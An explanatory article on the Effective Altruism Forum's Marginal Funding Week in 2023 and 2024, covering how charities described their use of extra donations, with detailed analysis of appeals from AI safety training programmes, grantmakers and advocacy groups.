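# Marginal Funding Week on the EA Forum, 2023 and 2024

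## What Marginal Funding Week was and how it was run

Marginal Funding Week is a theme week on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum in which charities write publicly about what they would do with additional donations. It first ran in November 2023 and returned in November 2024. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out where their money and working time do the most good. The Forum is the movement's main discussion site, and a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs it. The week falls in giving season, the last two months of the year, when many people decide on their donations. In both years it led up to the Donation Election, in which Forum users voted on how to divide a shared fund among the top three charities.

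### Why donors ask about the next dollar

Marginal funding is the next donation an organisation receives beyond what it already has or expects. What that money achieves per dollar can differ a good deal from the organisation's average. Suppose a charity spent $1 million last year and treated 100,000 people, at an average of $10 each. The next patient might cost $40 if the charity has already reached everyone who lives near its clinics, or $3 if most of last year's money went on building the clinics.

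*How would your project use extra funding?* (Toby Tremlett, 2024) invited charities to describe their plans, and Aaron Boddy answered for the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity for farmed shrimp. Grants already paid for the charity's salaries, travel and programme work in India until the end of 2026, so new money would go to its Humane Slaughter Initiative. The initiative supplies producers with stunners, machines that make shrimp unconscious before slaughter. Each stunner cost the charity $55,000, and every producer who received one was asked to commit to stunning at least 120 million shrimp a year. That works out to about 2,180 shrimp per dollar per year, which Boddy rounded down to "2,000+", a better figure than the charity's historical record.

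Angelina Li, a Forum user, objected that the calculation left out overheads. Li argued that salaries have to be paid, so good practice would include them in the denominator. As a rough correction, Li suggested multiplying the cost by the ratio of the charity's total costs to its non-operational costs. Boddy replied that the cost-effectiveness figure on the charity's website did include all its expenses. But when the charity appealed for marginal funding, it often pointed out that the next dollar did more than the average one, which Boddy thought unusual for an animal charity. Boddy conceded that this was a judgement call and that the true value of a marginal dollar lay somewhere between the two figures.

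Both of them have a point, because the two figures measure different things. Grants already covered the charity's staff salaries for 2025, so leaving them out shows what a donor deciding in November 2024 would add. But the funders who paid the salaries can claim credit for the same shrimp, and if each party counts only its own share of the cost, the claims add up to more shrimp than were actually stunned. The grants also end, so a donor who expects to support the charity past 2026 would be wise to use a figure closer to the full cost.

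Another exchange in the same thread shows how quickly a marginal figure can become outdated. Michael St Jules asked how many more stunners were worth buying. Boddy guessed 50 in total, which comes to $2.75 million at the quoted price, but warned that the number was very uncertain because the charity's real aim was to get welfare commitments from retailers. When St Jules asked again about 2025, Boddy answered on 2 December that the charity had no specific funding gap for that year because it had the money for its overheads and its target number of stunners. It could still use perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars as a reserve in case more producers came forward than planned, since an unexpected run of successes had once forced it to raise money in a hurry. A donation at that stage would therefore fund an additional stunner, and achieve the 2,000 shrimp per dollar, only if those extra producers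 came forward.

The effect of an extra donation also depends on what other donors give. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities to donors, was coming to the end of a multi-year grant and did not know whether the funder would renew it in full. Until it closed a gap of $500,000, any donation would go towards paying its seven existing staff. If the funder renewed the grant and other donors closed the rest of the gap, about $10,000 more would pay for software to save staff time, $50,000 for a communications firm to redesign the website, and $200,000 for one more employee for about two years.

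### The first edition, November 2023

Lizka Vaintrob organised the first Marginal Funding Week, which ran from 14 to 21 November 2023. Beforehand, *plans for Giving Season 2023* (2023) set out the organisers' aims, which were to improve conversations about giving and raise more money for effective projects, both that winter and in later years. Many projects were short of funds at the time. The organisers argued for this particular week on the grounds that donors need to know how a project would use extra money to judge whether it is cost-effective. They modelled the week on an earlier post about the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which uses donations to make grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. They said that post had been very useful for getting people to donate, but described their evidence as anecdotal.

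A charity could write a full post or leave a short answer under an open question about how projects would use extra funding. Vaintrob suggested that an answer name the project and the writer's role in it, link to any earlier discussion on the Forum, and describe the likely use of the money. Writers could also add a way to donate, impact evaluations or cost-effectiveness estimates. Readers could ask follow-up questions. People with no connection to a project could offer an informed guess about what it would do with more money, as long as they made clear that they were guessing.

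Some answers were close to what a donor would want. The Maternal Health Initiative, a young charity working in Ghana, set out four outcomes by the total it managed to raise:

| Total raised | What the charity expected to do |
|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | Shrink to a skeleton staff and apply for larger grants |
| $100,000 to $250,000 | Run a smaller 2024 programme, with about half as many facilities and roughly 50,000 fewer women reached |
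| $250,000 to $400,000 | Run the best version of its 2024 programme |
| Over $400,000 | Mostly build up runway (how long it could operate on money in hand) and fund work in 2025 |

A donor who knew roughly how the fundraising was going could tell what a further gift would do. Other groups could not be as exact. A member of the LTFF's team, who had not checked with colleagues, wrote that the use of a marginal donation depended on who applied for grants, and gave as a guide a few applications that the fund had recently narrowly rejected.

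Marginal Funding Week was the second of three themed weeks. The first, Effective Giving Spotlight (7 to 14 November), covered how to increase total giving, and people wrote about their experience of donating and fundraising. For the third, Donation Debate Week (21 to 28 November), the organisers hoped for rough cost-effectiveness calculations and open disagreement about where the money should go. Voting in the Donation Election opened on 1 December. The order made sense because charities described their plans before users debated them and voted.

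The 2023 rules did not, however, require candidates in the election to have described their plans. The organisers started the ballot with candidates they expected people to want. Until 21 November, anyone could add another by explaining on a form why the project was promising and raising at least $50 for it. Added projects had to be already listed on the platform of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The organisers said this was because the election ran on Giving What We Can's fundraising pages and they had little capacity to vet other projects. The restriction excluded some groups that wanted to stand. Doebem, a Brazilian charity evaluator, had answered the week's question in detail and asked to be a candidate, but it was not on the list, so the organisers could offer it only a place among the other donation links on the Forum.

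### What changed in 2024

Tremlett took over for the second edition, which ran from Monday 11 to Sunday 17 November 2024, with voting due to open the next day. The format hardly changed. Tremlett again posted an open question for short answers alongside the full posts, and again asked for the project's name, the writer's role and the likely use of donations. The only new prompt was about the effect of the money as well as its use. For example, if a donation would pay for an assistant, Tremlett asked how much more productive that would make the respondent and how it would affect the charity's results.

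This time, the week before Marginal Funding Week dealt with how the movement as a whole raises money. The organisers first called it Funding Diversification Week, but that name was too narrow for the range of questions they had in mind, as Will Howard (2024) explained in *What I’d like to see during Funding Strategy Week*. Discussion of the candidates ran alongside the voting, which lasted until 3 December, rather than in a separate debate week. Later events covered giving pledges and celebrated the year's donations.

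The larger change was that a charity could stand in the election only if it published a post or an answer during Marginal Funding Week and told Tremlett that it wanted to stand. The Forum's index page for the week, *Marginal Funding Week (2024)* (2024), gives the success of the first edition as the reason. It says the 2023 posts had brought in significant direct donations and had seemed to influence the vote, but gives no figures for either effect. The rule also stopped well-known charities from collecting votes without saying what they would do with the money, as they could in 2023, because every candidate now had to publish a plan that readers could question.

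When One Acre Fund, which sells seed and fertiliser on credit to small farmers in Africa, asked for money to expand, Tremlett asked how it compared with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. Claire McGuinness replied for the fund that each donated dollar produced $3.90 in extra farm profit, compared with $1 for a cash transfer. Tremlett doubted the $1 figure, since someone who receives $100 and buys a goat can sell the milk and end up with more than $100 of value. The $3.90 figure may not apply to the expansion either, because it is the return on the programme as a whole, and new farmers might cost more or less to serve.

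The second entry condition was that a candidate had to be a registered charity in the United Kingdom or a 501(c)(3), the standard tax-exempt form of charity in the United States. The list from Giving What We Can no longer applied. Effective Ventures, the charity group that included CEA, now held the money, and its small operations team had to handle the legal and financial side of every grant. One commenter called the restriction damaging and arbitrary. Others defended it because an American charity faces a lot of paperwork when it gives to an organisation without the same status. The Forum team expected that a project with no registration of its own could still enter through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that accepts money on its behalf. Overall, the new rules let in more candidates than the old list had, but they caused some confusion. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions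 public reviews of research, published a post and only afterwards noticed that he also had to message Tremlett.

Charities that could not or did not want to stand as candidates were still welcome to post. A coding college in Zimbabwe and a Nigerian laboratory studying viruses that kill bacteria answered the 2024 question.

Tremlett (2025), in *Giving Season 2025 Announcement*, estimated that organisations which posted on the Forum during the 2024 giving season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result. This is the organisers' own figure for the whole season, and Tremlett does not explain the calculation. Even $150,000 is small compared with some of the appeals. New Incentives, which pays small sums to families in northern Nigeria who vaccinate their children, had a funding gap of $30.5 million. But a share of the money raised could matter a great deal to a group that needed to fund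 one more salary.

### Who took part

The 2023 index page, *Marginal Funding Week (Giving Season 2023)*, lists 19 full posts besides the open question and a guide to the election's candidates. The 2024 page lists 42 besides the question, including a few published after the week ended. Animal welfare was the largest cause in 2024, with 15 posts on subjects from caged hens to insects. Others came from charities working on malaria, drug-resistant infections, mental health, violence against women, climate, pandemic detection and food supply after a global catastrophe, and from groups that support the effective altruism movement itself. In a November 2024 post, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for movement-building projects, said it was not then short of money and did not ask for any.

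AI safety was a small part of this. Counting short answers as well as full posts, the participants were:

- **2023:** the LTFF; MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors; PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers who draw on the study of natural intelligence; and the writer of an appeal for AI safety political advocacy in the United States.
- **2024:** the LTFF, MATS and PIBBSS again; Apart Research, which runs short research events and a fellowship; the Existential Risk Observatory, which works through the media; the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds estimation software and is only partly an AI safety group; PauseAI US, a campaign group; and Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy.

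The LTFF published its two 2024 posts late, on 29 November and 3 December, the last day of voting. Two prominent AI safety organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), do not appear on the 2024 index page.

### Later editions

The week ran for a third time from 17 to 23 November 2025. Howard and Tremlett (2025), in *What would your organisation do with extra funding?*, asked the question in almost the same words as the year before, and organisations still had to post to enter the election. The written rules now allowed for fiscal sponsorship. The Forum team built a separate page to display the posts to donors who did not know the site.

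Austin Chen published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* on 26 November 2026 for that year's Funding Strategy Week, a theme week that came just before Marginal Funding Week in 2024 and 2025. It is unconfirmed whether a fourth Marginal Funding Week followed.

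## What research and training groups said a donation would buy

Several of the participating AI safety groups spent most of their money training newcomers to research how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, or paying researchers already doing that work. They could therefore tell donors roughly how much each person would cost.

### Places at MATS and PIBBSS

MATS runs a mentoring programme for new researchers, whom it calls scholars, in Berkeley, California. The programme takes place twice a year and lasts about ten weeks. In November 2023, MATS had money for about 50 scholars and 23 mentors in the programme starting that January. Up to seven more mentors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, were interested in joining. With them, MATS could take another 10 to 15 scholars at $21,000 each, or $210,000 to $315,000 in total. This was a good case for marginal funding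 because MATS had already found the mentors and seemed to lack only the money.

A year later, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied to Tremlett's open question that a place cost $35,000 and that MATS wanted to add mentors and scholars to its summer 2025 programme. Donations through Manifund, a website where people fund individual projects, had already paid for about 11 extra scholars. Kidd did not explain why a place cost two-thirds more than in 2023, and nobody in the thread asked. He also did not say how many mentors were waiting this time, but they do not seem to have been scarce. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to be mentors that summer and 57 took part.

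In 2023 PIBBSS, which recruits from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and law, was choosing its first research affiliates, who would get a salary and support for longer projects. It expected to take four to six and wanted to make at least two more offers, each costing $35,000 for six months. Depending on when a donation arrived, PIBBSS might instead spend it on affiliates in the next round or on extending the contracts of existing ones.

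One reader asked for more detail, pointing out that an earlier write-up of the programme did not link to any research results. PIBBSS published a retrospective in 2024, too late to help anyone decide that giving season. In it, Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised the 2023 summer fellowship, said that 18 fellows and 11 mentors worked together for three months, the second half in Prague. The projects they listed included a published paper by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on using strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear the cost of risks they cannot insure. Another project was a search for a decision-making algorithm with a set of desirable properties, which found one that had many of them but lacked some important ones. One fellow had submitted no written work.

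This answered the reader's question about the fellowship, but the 2023 appeal was for the affiliates, who only started in January 2024. The retrospective also relies on the views of organisers, fellows and mentors. It does not compare the fellows with applicants PIBBSS turned down, so it is hard to tell how many fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway.

By its 2024 appeal, PIBBSS had more research to show. Its Manifund page cited a paper by Shai and colleagues on how transformers, the networks behind language models, represent what they have inferred about the source of their data (PIBBSS, 2024). PIBBSS said it was the year's most upvoted research post on two forums where AI safety researchers publish. Other researchers had at least read the work, though upvotes measure interest more than importance.

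Dušan Nešić, who ran PIBBSS's operations, wrote in the 2024 thread that extra donations would most likely pay for affiliates' salaries or for summer fellows, at about $20,000 per additional fellow for three months. That price applied only if PIBBSS first raised enough to cover its fixed costs, and it had only about six months of runway. Nešić was fairly optimistic about raising the money, but without it the fellowship might not have run.

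### Apart Research's price list

Apart Research quoted much lower prices. The most promising participants in its weekend events, which it calls sprints or hackathons, go on to the fellowship and develop their work into a paper. Esben Kran, its co-founder, wrote in 2024 that the average direct cost was about $3,000 per fellow, and that a sprint participant could cost as little as $30. Kran then listed some projects that a donation could pay for:

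- **$7,000 to $25,000:** a better website and documentation and, at the upper end, public access to Apart's internal training materials.
- **$10,000 to $20,000:** outreach to professional groups that are underrepresented in AI safety.
- **$15,000 to $30,000:** follow-up work on existing research, such as moving Apart's cybersecurity tests to Inspect, the software used by the UK government's AI safety institute.
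- **$20,000:** sending a second member of each team to conferences, at about $2,000 per person.

A donor could see roughly what $20,000 would buy, but Kran did not rank the items or say which ones Apart would pay for anyway if its general fundraising went well. As evidence of past work, Kran cited 13 peer-reviewed papers since 2023 and an increase from 17 to 35 fellows between the first and third quarters of 2024.

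The $3,000 was a direct cost, so it probably left out most of the staff who run the fellowship. In 2025, Apart Research appealed for $954,800 to cover 12 months, 73% of it for eight full-time staff. It planned to support at least 30 fellows at any given time, each for three to six months, or about 60 to 120 a year. Dividing the whole budget by those numbers gives about $8,000 to $16,000 per fellow. This overstates the cost of the fellowship, because the budget also covered the sprints, but $3,000 is too low if donations are also needed to pay the staff. Apart's own figure in the 2025 appeal was $5,000 per fellow, including attendance at a conference.

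### Grants that the LTFF almost made

The Long-Term Future Fund could not quote a price per person because it did not know who would apply next. In August 2023, three months before the first Marginal Funding Week, it instead gave examples of what it might fund at various budgets. One of the fund's managers scores each application from -5 to +5, other managers may add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, then 2.9. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs from the top down to see which ones each budget would cover. Parikh and Linch Zhang picked applications at random from each budget range, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples so that readers could not identify the applicants.

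The example grants get weaker as the budget grows. With $1 million to spend over six months, the fund might give a researcher with a PhD in machine learning $120,000 for a year's work on interpreting AI models. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 to translate a blog series into Spanish. With $10 million, it might spend $2,000 to send a student to a conference to present a paper that the managers did not consider particularly impactful. The threshold of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million budgets, so donors still had only a rough idea of what their money would fund.

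The narrowly rejected applications that a member of the LTFF's team listed that November were more specific:

- **$50,000:** about six months of work on applying theoretical ideas about agency to existing AI models.
- **$45,000:** about nine months of research on how language models form and express beliefs, including ways to detect when they lie.
- **$25,000:** about four months of research on recovering from global disasters.
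- **$5,000:** about three months for a mathematical physics graduate to research how AI systems could learn human values.

The fund thought the $5,000 applicant had a very strong record but rejected the application partly because it doubted the project could make progress.

The LTFF also told donors about a matching offer from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, on up to $1.75 million of their donations. Those donors had given $1.28 million so far, and the LTFF member guessed that there was a 60% chance of reaching the limit. If others were going to reach it anyway, a new donation would bring in nothing extra from Open Philanthropy, so each new dollar would bring in about 80 cents on average (40% of $2). Open Philanthropy would presumably have spent that money on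 something else, so the match mattered most to donors who thought the LTFF would use it better.

The Long-Term Future Fund used the method again a year later in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, from November 2024, which gives nine fictional examples. The cheapest is $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs, and the most expensive is $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on how predictable AI systems are. This time the fund mixed grants it had narrowly accepted with ones it had narrowly rejected. A reader said they missed knowing which were which, and asked whether rejected applicants could have got through by requesting 10% to 25% less. Knowing which grants were accepted matters to a donor because those grants would have happened without them. It matters less for judging quality, since the fund said in 2023, in reply to a similar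 issue, that grants just above the bar looked much like those just below it.

Narrowly rejected grants are a reasonable guide to what a small donation would fund. If similar people keep applying, a little more money lowers the threshold slightly and pays for the sort of project that just missed it. The scores are also most precise near the threshold, because managers spend little time scoring applications that are clearly good or bad. But the threshold can move before the donation is spent. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by August 2023.

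The LTFF said in 2023 that it fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for, so it might use extra money to pay some of them in full instead of funding new projects. An extra $20,000 also cannot fund an application for several hundred thousand dollars. Two of the nine examples in 2024 were about biosecurity, and they accounted for $145,000 of the total $566,000. If the list was typical, a donor who cared only about AI should have expected about a quarter of their money to go to something else.

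Readers also cannot check what happened to the rejected projects, because the examples are fictional. Some of the real applicants may have found the money elsewhere or done the work in their spare time. In those cases a donation to the LTFF would have achieved less than the full value of the project.

### Keeping a team or expanding it

Ozzie Gooen, who directs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), wrote in 2024 that it wanted about $200,000 more for 2025 to cover its two staff and their expenses, and would be keen to expand if donors were interested. Among the groups with an AI safety connection in that year's thread, only QURI's answer drew questions from readers.

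The Forum user Jason asked about the total budget, since $200,000 seemed a large funding gap for a two-person organisation so close to the new year. Gooen replied that QURI had raised $62,000, all from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The budget was therefore about $262,000, of which roughly $200,000 was the cost of employing two senior software engineers. Jason thought the budget sensible but was surprised that QURI had raised only 24% of it, because such a large shortfall suggested an emergency even though QURI was talking about expanding as if things were going well.

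This was because Gooen was in talks with another donor who might cover most of the gap. Jason concluded that a reader's donation might do anything from "keeping the lights on" to paying for some expansion, depending on what that donor decided. Gooen agreed that QURI risked losing its current team, and said it could also make good use of one or two more people. The original appeal had mentioned both possibilities but not that they depended on the other donor's decision. QURI also had a few months of reserves, so a shortfall would not have closed it immediately.

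Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier then asked who used QURI's estimation software. Gooen said that use of Guesstimate, QURI's older tool, was slowly falling, but that it was still much more popular than Squiggle, the newer tool QURI was developing. The biggest success had been a detailed model of the value of grants at the FTX Future Fund, which ended when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed. Gooen admitted that the usage figures alone were "not as impressive as I'd like" and argued that QURI was better seen as a research project. Donors who wanted to fund a widely used tool had good reason to hesitate, while those who wanted to pay for experiments could still find the case convincing but had less evidence to judge it by.

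### What $105,000 would buy

The same sum would buy much more in some of these appeals than in others. The table shows what $105,000 would buy at the quoted prices.

| Use | Price each | Number | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS place, 2023 price | $21,000 | 5 | About 10 weeks |
| MATS place, 2024 price | $35,000 | 3 | About 10 weeks |
| PIBBSS affiliate, 2023 | $35,000 | 3 | 6 months |
| PIBBSS summer fellow, 2024 | $20,000 | 5, with $5,000 left over | 3 months |
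| Apart fellowship, 2024 direct cost | $3,000 | 35 | 3 to 6 months, part-time |
| LTFF example: standards for screening DNA orders | $105,000 | 1 | 10 months |

Apart can support 35 people for the money MATS needs to support three, but that doesn't make it 12 times as cost-effective. MATS gives its scholars housing and an office in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. Apart's fellows work remotely and part-time, and its description of the fellowship mentions computing resources, project management and mentoring but no stipend. Apart also quoted only a direct cost. The same money would fund 21 fellowships at its 2025 price of $5,000, and between six and 13 at the $8,000 to $16,000 implied by its whole budget.

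The value of funding an extra place depends on who gets it. If a programme ranks its applicants well, the next person it admits will be a little weaker than those already in, so the average record of its alumni will overstate what a donation achieves. If the ranking is mostly guesswork, the next person may be just as good. Admitting an experienced programmer who moves into AI safety two years sooner because of a cheap part-time fellowship could easily do more good than admitting a graduate student who would have entered the field anyway. None of the appeals included a comparison with rejected applicants that would help settle this.

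The programmes also share credit for some of the same people, so adding up the success stories of all three groups would count some careers more than once. Hoelscher-Obermaier was a PIBBSS fellow in 2023 and later became Apart's research director, and Apart lists places at MATS among its participants' achievements.

The value of a donation also depends on whether someone else would have paid. Extra money for a programme with a large and loyal funder may only reduce what that funder gives next time. A programme without such a funder is more likely to need the donation, but also more likely to close before the work is finished. These groups were in very different positions, as events after 2024 showed.

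### What happened next

MATS kept growing. In November 2025 Kidd described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but still asked for donations. He put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, nearly double the 2023 figure. Donations would help MATS grow from 100 to 120 fellows per programme, run a third programme each year and start a residency for senior researchers. Kidd reported that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 were working on AI safety.

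Some of that expansion has happened. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS scheduled its first autumn programme for September to December 2026. For summer 2027, MATS is offering each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing resources and free housing. The stipend and computing alone total $43,200, more than the $40,800 that Kidd quoted, so either the cost has risen again or Kidd's figure did not count the computing at full value.

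PIBBSS got the large grant it needed about five months after its 2024 appeal. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship in April 2025. PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, though the fellowship keeps the old name. The 2026 summer programme in London offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. PIBBSS planned to start its first winter fellowship in November 2026, in Cape Town.

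Apart nearly ran out of money. It warned that its funding would end in June 2025 and that it might have to disband its team. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, a donor who had given about $300 the previous December asked what had gone wrong and whether Apart had hired too quickly. Apart replied that it had confidently expected a grant from the LTFF because it had outperformed its previous one. Apart said the LTFF manager who assessed the new application had rated it second highest of those they handled, but the fund was itself short of money and rejected the request because of its size. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart had hoped. Apart admitted that it had planned its growth assuming funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. It could still get grants for specific research projects fairly easily, but very few funders would pay for its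 general work bringing people into the field.

Apart survived with a smaller team. Kran became chairman and interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor, as Apart told donors during the fundraiser. By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff and was holding a hackathon with more than 1,000 participants. It again asked for about $5,000 per fellow, but said this was an average and that adding someone to an existing group would cost much less. It also said it was at capacity and wanted about $90,000 for another project manager so that it could accept more people. An extra fellow is therefore cheap only while existing staff have time for them, and after that donors also have to help pay for the manager.

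## How advocacy groups made their case and how donors judged it

Groups that try to change public opinion or the law can tell donors what a protest or an article costs, but nobody knows how many it takes to change a policy. Training programmes, by contrast, can tell donors the cost of one more place. In both years, the advocacy groups' strongest argument for donations was that larger funders could not or would not pay for the work.

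### Elmore's case for small donors

Holly Elmore made this argument on the first day of Marginal Funding Week in 2023. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, had left a research job at Rethink Priorities to campaign for a moratorium on more powerful AI. In a funding proposal on Manifund that July, Elmore (2023) wrote that people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy, and worried that Manifund could not support the project. Manifund funded it under a special contract, because its usual one limited recipients to what a 501(c)(3) charity may do.

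The November post began with the legal limits on funding lobbying. Most grantmakers in effective altruism were 501(c)(3) charities, which can fund only a limited amount of lobbying, and Elmore said many had gone further and restricted their grants to charitable purposes. Individuals can give to anyone, including a lone campaigner or a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit with much more freedom to lobby. These gifts are not tax-deductible, but that makes no difference to many small donors. American taxpayers can either list their deductible expenses or take a standard deduction, which was $13,850 for a single person in 2023. Someone whose deductible expenses total less than that saves no tax by giving to a charity, so they give up no tax benefit by funding a lobbying group instead.

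Elmore also suggested giving directly to campaigners, partly to avoid a fund's overheads. Linch Zhang of the LTFF replied that overheads were low. EA Funds, which includes the LTFF, had spent about $700,000 the year before to distribute more than $30 million, or less than 2.5%. A donor who bypasses a fund therefore saves very little and has to do the vetting themselves.

The legal argument is right about some kinds of money, but charities can still fund a lot of advocacy. Inside Philanthropy's *What Can—and Can't—Philanthropy Do in Terms of Advocacy, Policy, and Politics?* explains that private foundations cannot lobby or directly pay for lobbying. According to *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think*, charitable money cannot support election campaigns, but it can pay for research, non-partisan education and a limited amount of lobbying. In 2024 Elmore told donors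 that PauseAI US, the campaign group Elmore had since founded, could spend roughly 20% of its budget on lobbying as a charity, which came to nearly $60,000 a year. Elmore did not expect to need 501(c)(4) money for a while, so the law was not the main reason the group was short of funds.

The reluctance of large funders explains more. Elmore's *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* said that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". Open Philanthropy's staff may also have disagreed with the strategy. One of them wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, and that public argument was a small part of what was needed. Someone who believes that would probably pass over a protest group even if funding it carried no political risk.

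Donors need to know which explanation is right. If a funder likes a project but cannot be seen to support it, a small donor can get unusually good value by giving to it. If the funder thinks the project is weak, the donor is disagreeing with people who have probably spent more time on the question. A reader later raised this question about the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that Elmore had named in 2023 as a good place to give. The reader argued that if politics were the only obstacle, funders could have quietly recommended the group to donors who were freer to support it.

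### Should small donors fill the gaps?

The same question came up for the whole movement in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, had decided to stop funding several areas and, by default, not to enter new ones. *An update from Good Ventures* lists the question of whether digital minds could deserve moral concern among the subjects it would not fund.

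Just before Marginal Funding Week, Ariel Simnegar (2024) argued in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* that donors should look at everything the movement spends and give only to the cause that is most underfunded by their own values. Simnegar compared this to a shared fund in which ten people each manage $1 million and nine of them buy only stocks. If Alice, the tenth, wants the fund as a whole to hold 70% stocks and 30% bonds, she should put her entire $1 million into bonds, although she would buy mostly stocks if she controlled the whole fund.

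This did not help AI safety as a cause. Simnegar would have given the largest share of the movement's money to longtermism, which focuses on humanity's long-run future and includes much of AI safety. But longtermism already received 16.2% of that money, compared with 5.5% for animal welfare, so Simnegar concluded that donating only to animal welfare was best. Within AI safety, though, the rule favours giving to advocacy if the donor thinks research gets too large a share.

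One reader objected that the rule was uncooperative, using the example of a fund run by 100 managers. Half want only stocks, and half want an even split between stocks and bonds. If they all invest according to their own views, the fund is 75% stocks, which is a reasonable compromise. If the second group buys only bonds to offset the first, the fund is evenly split and the second group gets everything it wanted. The rule also rewards donors for keeping their plans secret. Simnegar agreed that these would be awful norms and that people should not follow the rule all the way. The reader did not object to filling gaps left by Good Ventures, because Good Ventures had not decided that those areas needed less money and its co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, had said he welcomed other funders.

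Trevor Levin worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy but was writing in a personal capacity. Levin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, described four kinds of work where individual donors could add something:

- projects that would be less effective or less independent if a major funder paid for most of the work
- projects that major funders cannot find or assess in time, such as urgent events and career changes
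- political campaigns and other work where the law limits the size of donations
- areas that major funders have decided not to support.

This is easier to apply than Simnegar's rule because a donor can look for a specific reason a project lacks money without working out how the whole movement should spend its budget. It also gives a better reason for wanting many donors than Elmore's post did, which is that a group that criticises AI companies or lobbies politicians is more independent if no single funder can close it.

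However, Levin gave little public advice on advocacy. Levin mainly recommended Epoch, which researches trends in AI and would use small donations for short reports and data. Asked which neglected areas to support, Levin mentioned some forms of policy advocacy but had no specific opportunity to pitch publicly. Levin offered to discuss advocacy and political campaigns privately with people planning to give about $25,000 or more over the next couple of years, which left smaller donors to judge the public appeals themselves.

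### What three groups asked for

PauseAI US campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It had received several early grants through the SFF but nothing in the main 2024 round, and had money only until the end of the year. Elmore asked for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025. The group budgeted $260,000 a year for three salaries, about $24,000 for running costs and up to $15,000 for events. With the money, it planned to hold a protest every quarter, hand out leaflets monthly and run at least two lobbying events. Felix De Simone, who ran its lobbying, had met 16 congressional offices since August and hoped to meet more than 50 others over the next six months.

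When a reader asked what would happen if the appeal fell short, Elmore said the smallest version of PauseAI US was one person earning enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first donations would therefore keep the organisation open, and later ones would pay to keep the rest of its staff. One supporter gave a bitcoin worth about $90,000, or 60% of the target, so small donations after that were more likely to pay for staff than to prevent closure.

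The reader also asked what the SFF had said, since one funder's refusal can be a warning to others. Elmore was still waiting for feedback. Some commenters suspected a conflict of interest because Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the SFF, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. But people other than Tallinn make the SFF's funding decisions, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that his investments had affected this one.

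The Midas Project, which pressures AI companies to improve how they govern themselves and assess risks, asked for $119,000 to keep running until mid-2025. It had started that summer with about $25,000 and could pay its director but little else. An extra $30,000 would let it hire a second full-time person, which the director thought would help most. Some institutional funders had told the group that its adversarial work carried reputational and legal risks for them. The group was unusually frank about its results. It said it did not yet have a strong record of changing companies' behavior and would consider closing or switching strategy if that continued.

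The Existential Risk Observatory gave donors the most figures. Answering Tremlett's open question, its director, Otto Barten, quoted prices of about $35,000 for two articles in leading media and ten supporting pieces, $20,000 for an event, and $18,000 for a paper on the design of an AI safety treaty. With about five months of runway, the group would use most new money to continue its existing work. As evidence, Barten said that 34% to 50% of surveyed readers newly connected AI with human extinction after reading one of its articles, and that the effect lasted for about half of them.

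Each survey had 50 respondents, so those percentages represent 17 to 25 people per article. The margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points, so an article that scored 50% may be no more persuasive than one that scored 34%. The surveys are reasonable evidence that reading an article can make people think of the idea, but much weaker evidence of what happens outside a survey, where many people skim the headline or never see the article. People who have just read about AI and extinction may also guess what answer the researchers want, and the appeal mentions no comparison group that read something else.

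Even a lasting change in awareness may not change policy. Barten argued that low awareness, about 15% of the American public by the group's own measure, was a major reason bills to reduce AI risk failed, but the surveys do not test that claim. The appeal also did not include the number of people who read each article, so donors could not work out the cost of informing one person.

### How Michael Dickens chose

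Michael Dickens reviewed 28 organisations working on AI risk and published his reasoning in November 2024, during the voting.

Dickens first chose a type of work, preferring advocacy to policy research, and was less optimistic about technical research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Dickens then looked for groups that openly made preventing extinction their priority and were willing to oppose AI companies. For each group, Dickens used public information to judge what it had done, made rough cost-effectiveness models in some cases, and considered whether it needed the money. Dickens was also concerned that people who prioritise extinction risk often disregard the welfare of animals and other non-human beings.

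| Dickens's verdict | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Top candidates | MIRI, Palisade, PauseAI US, Center for AI Policy, AI Safety and Governance Fund |
| Good but not short of funds | CAIS, Future of Life Institute |
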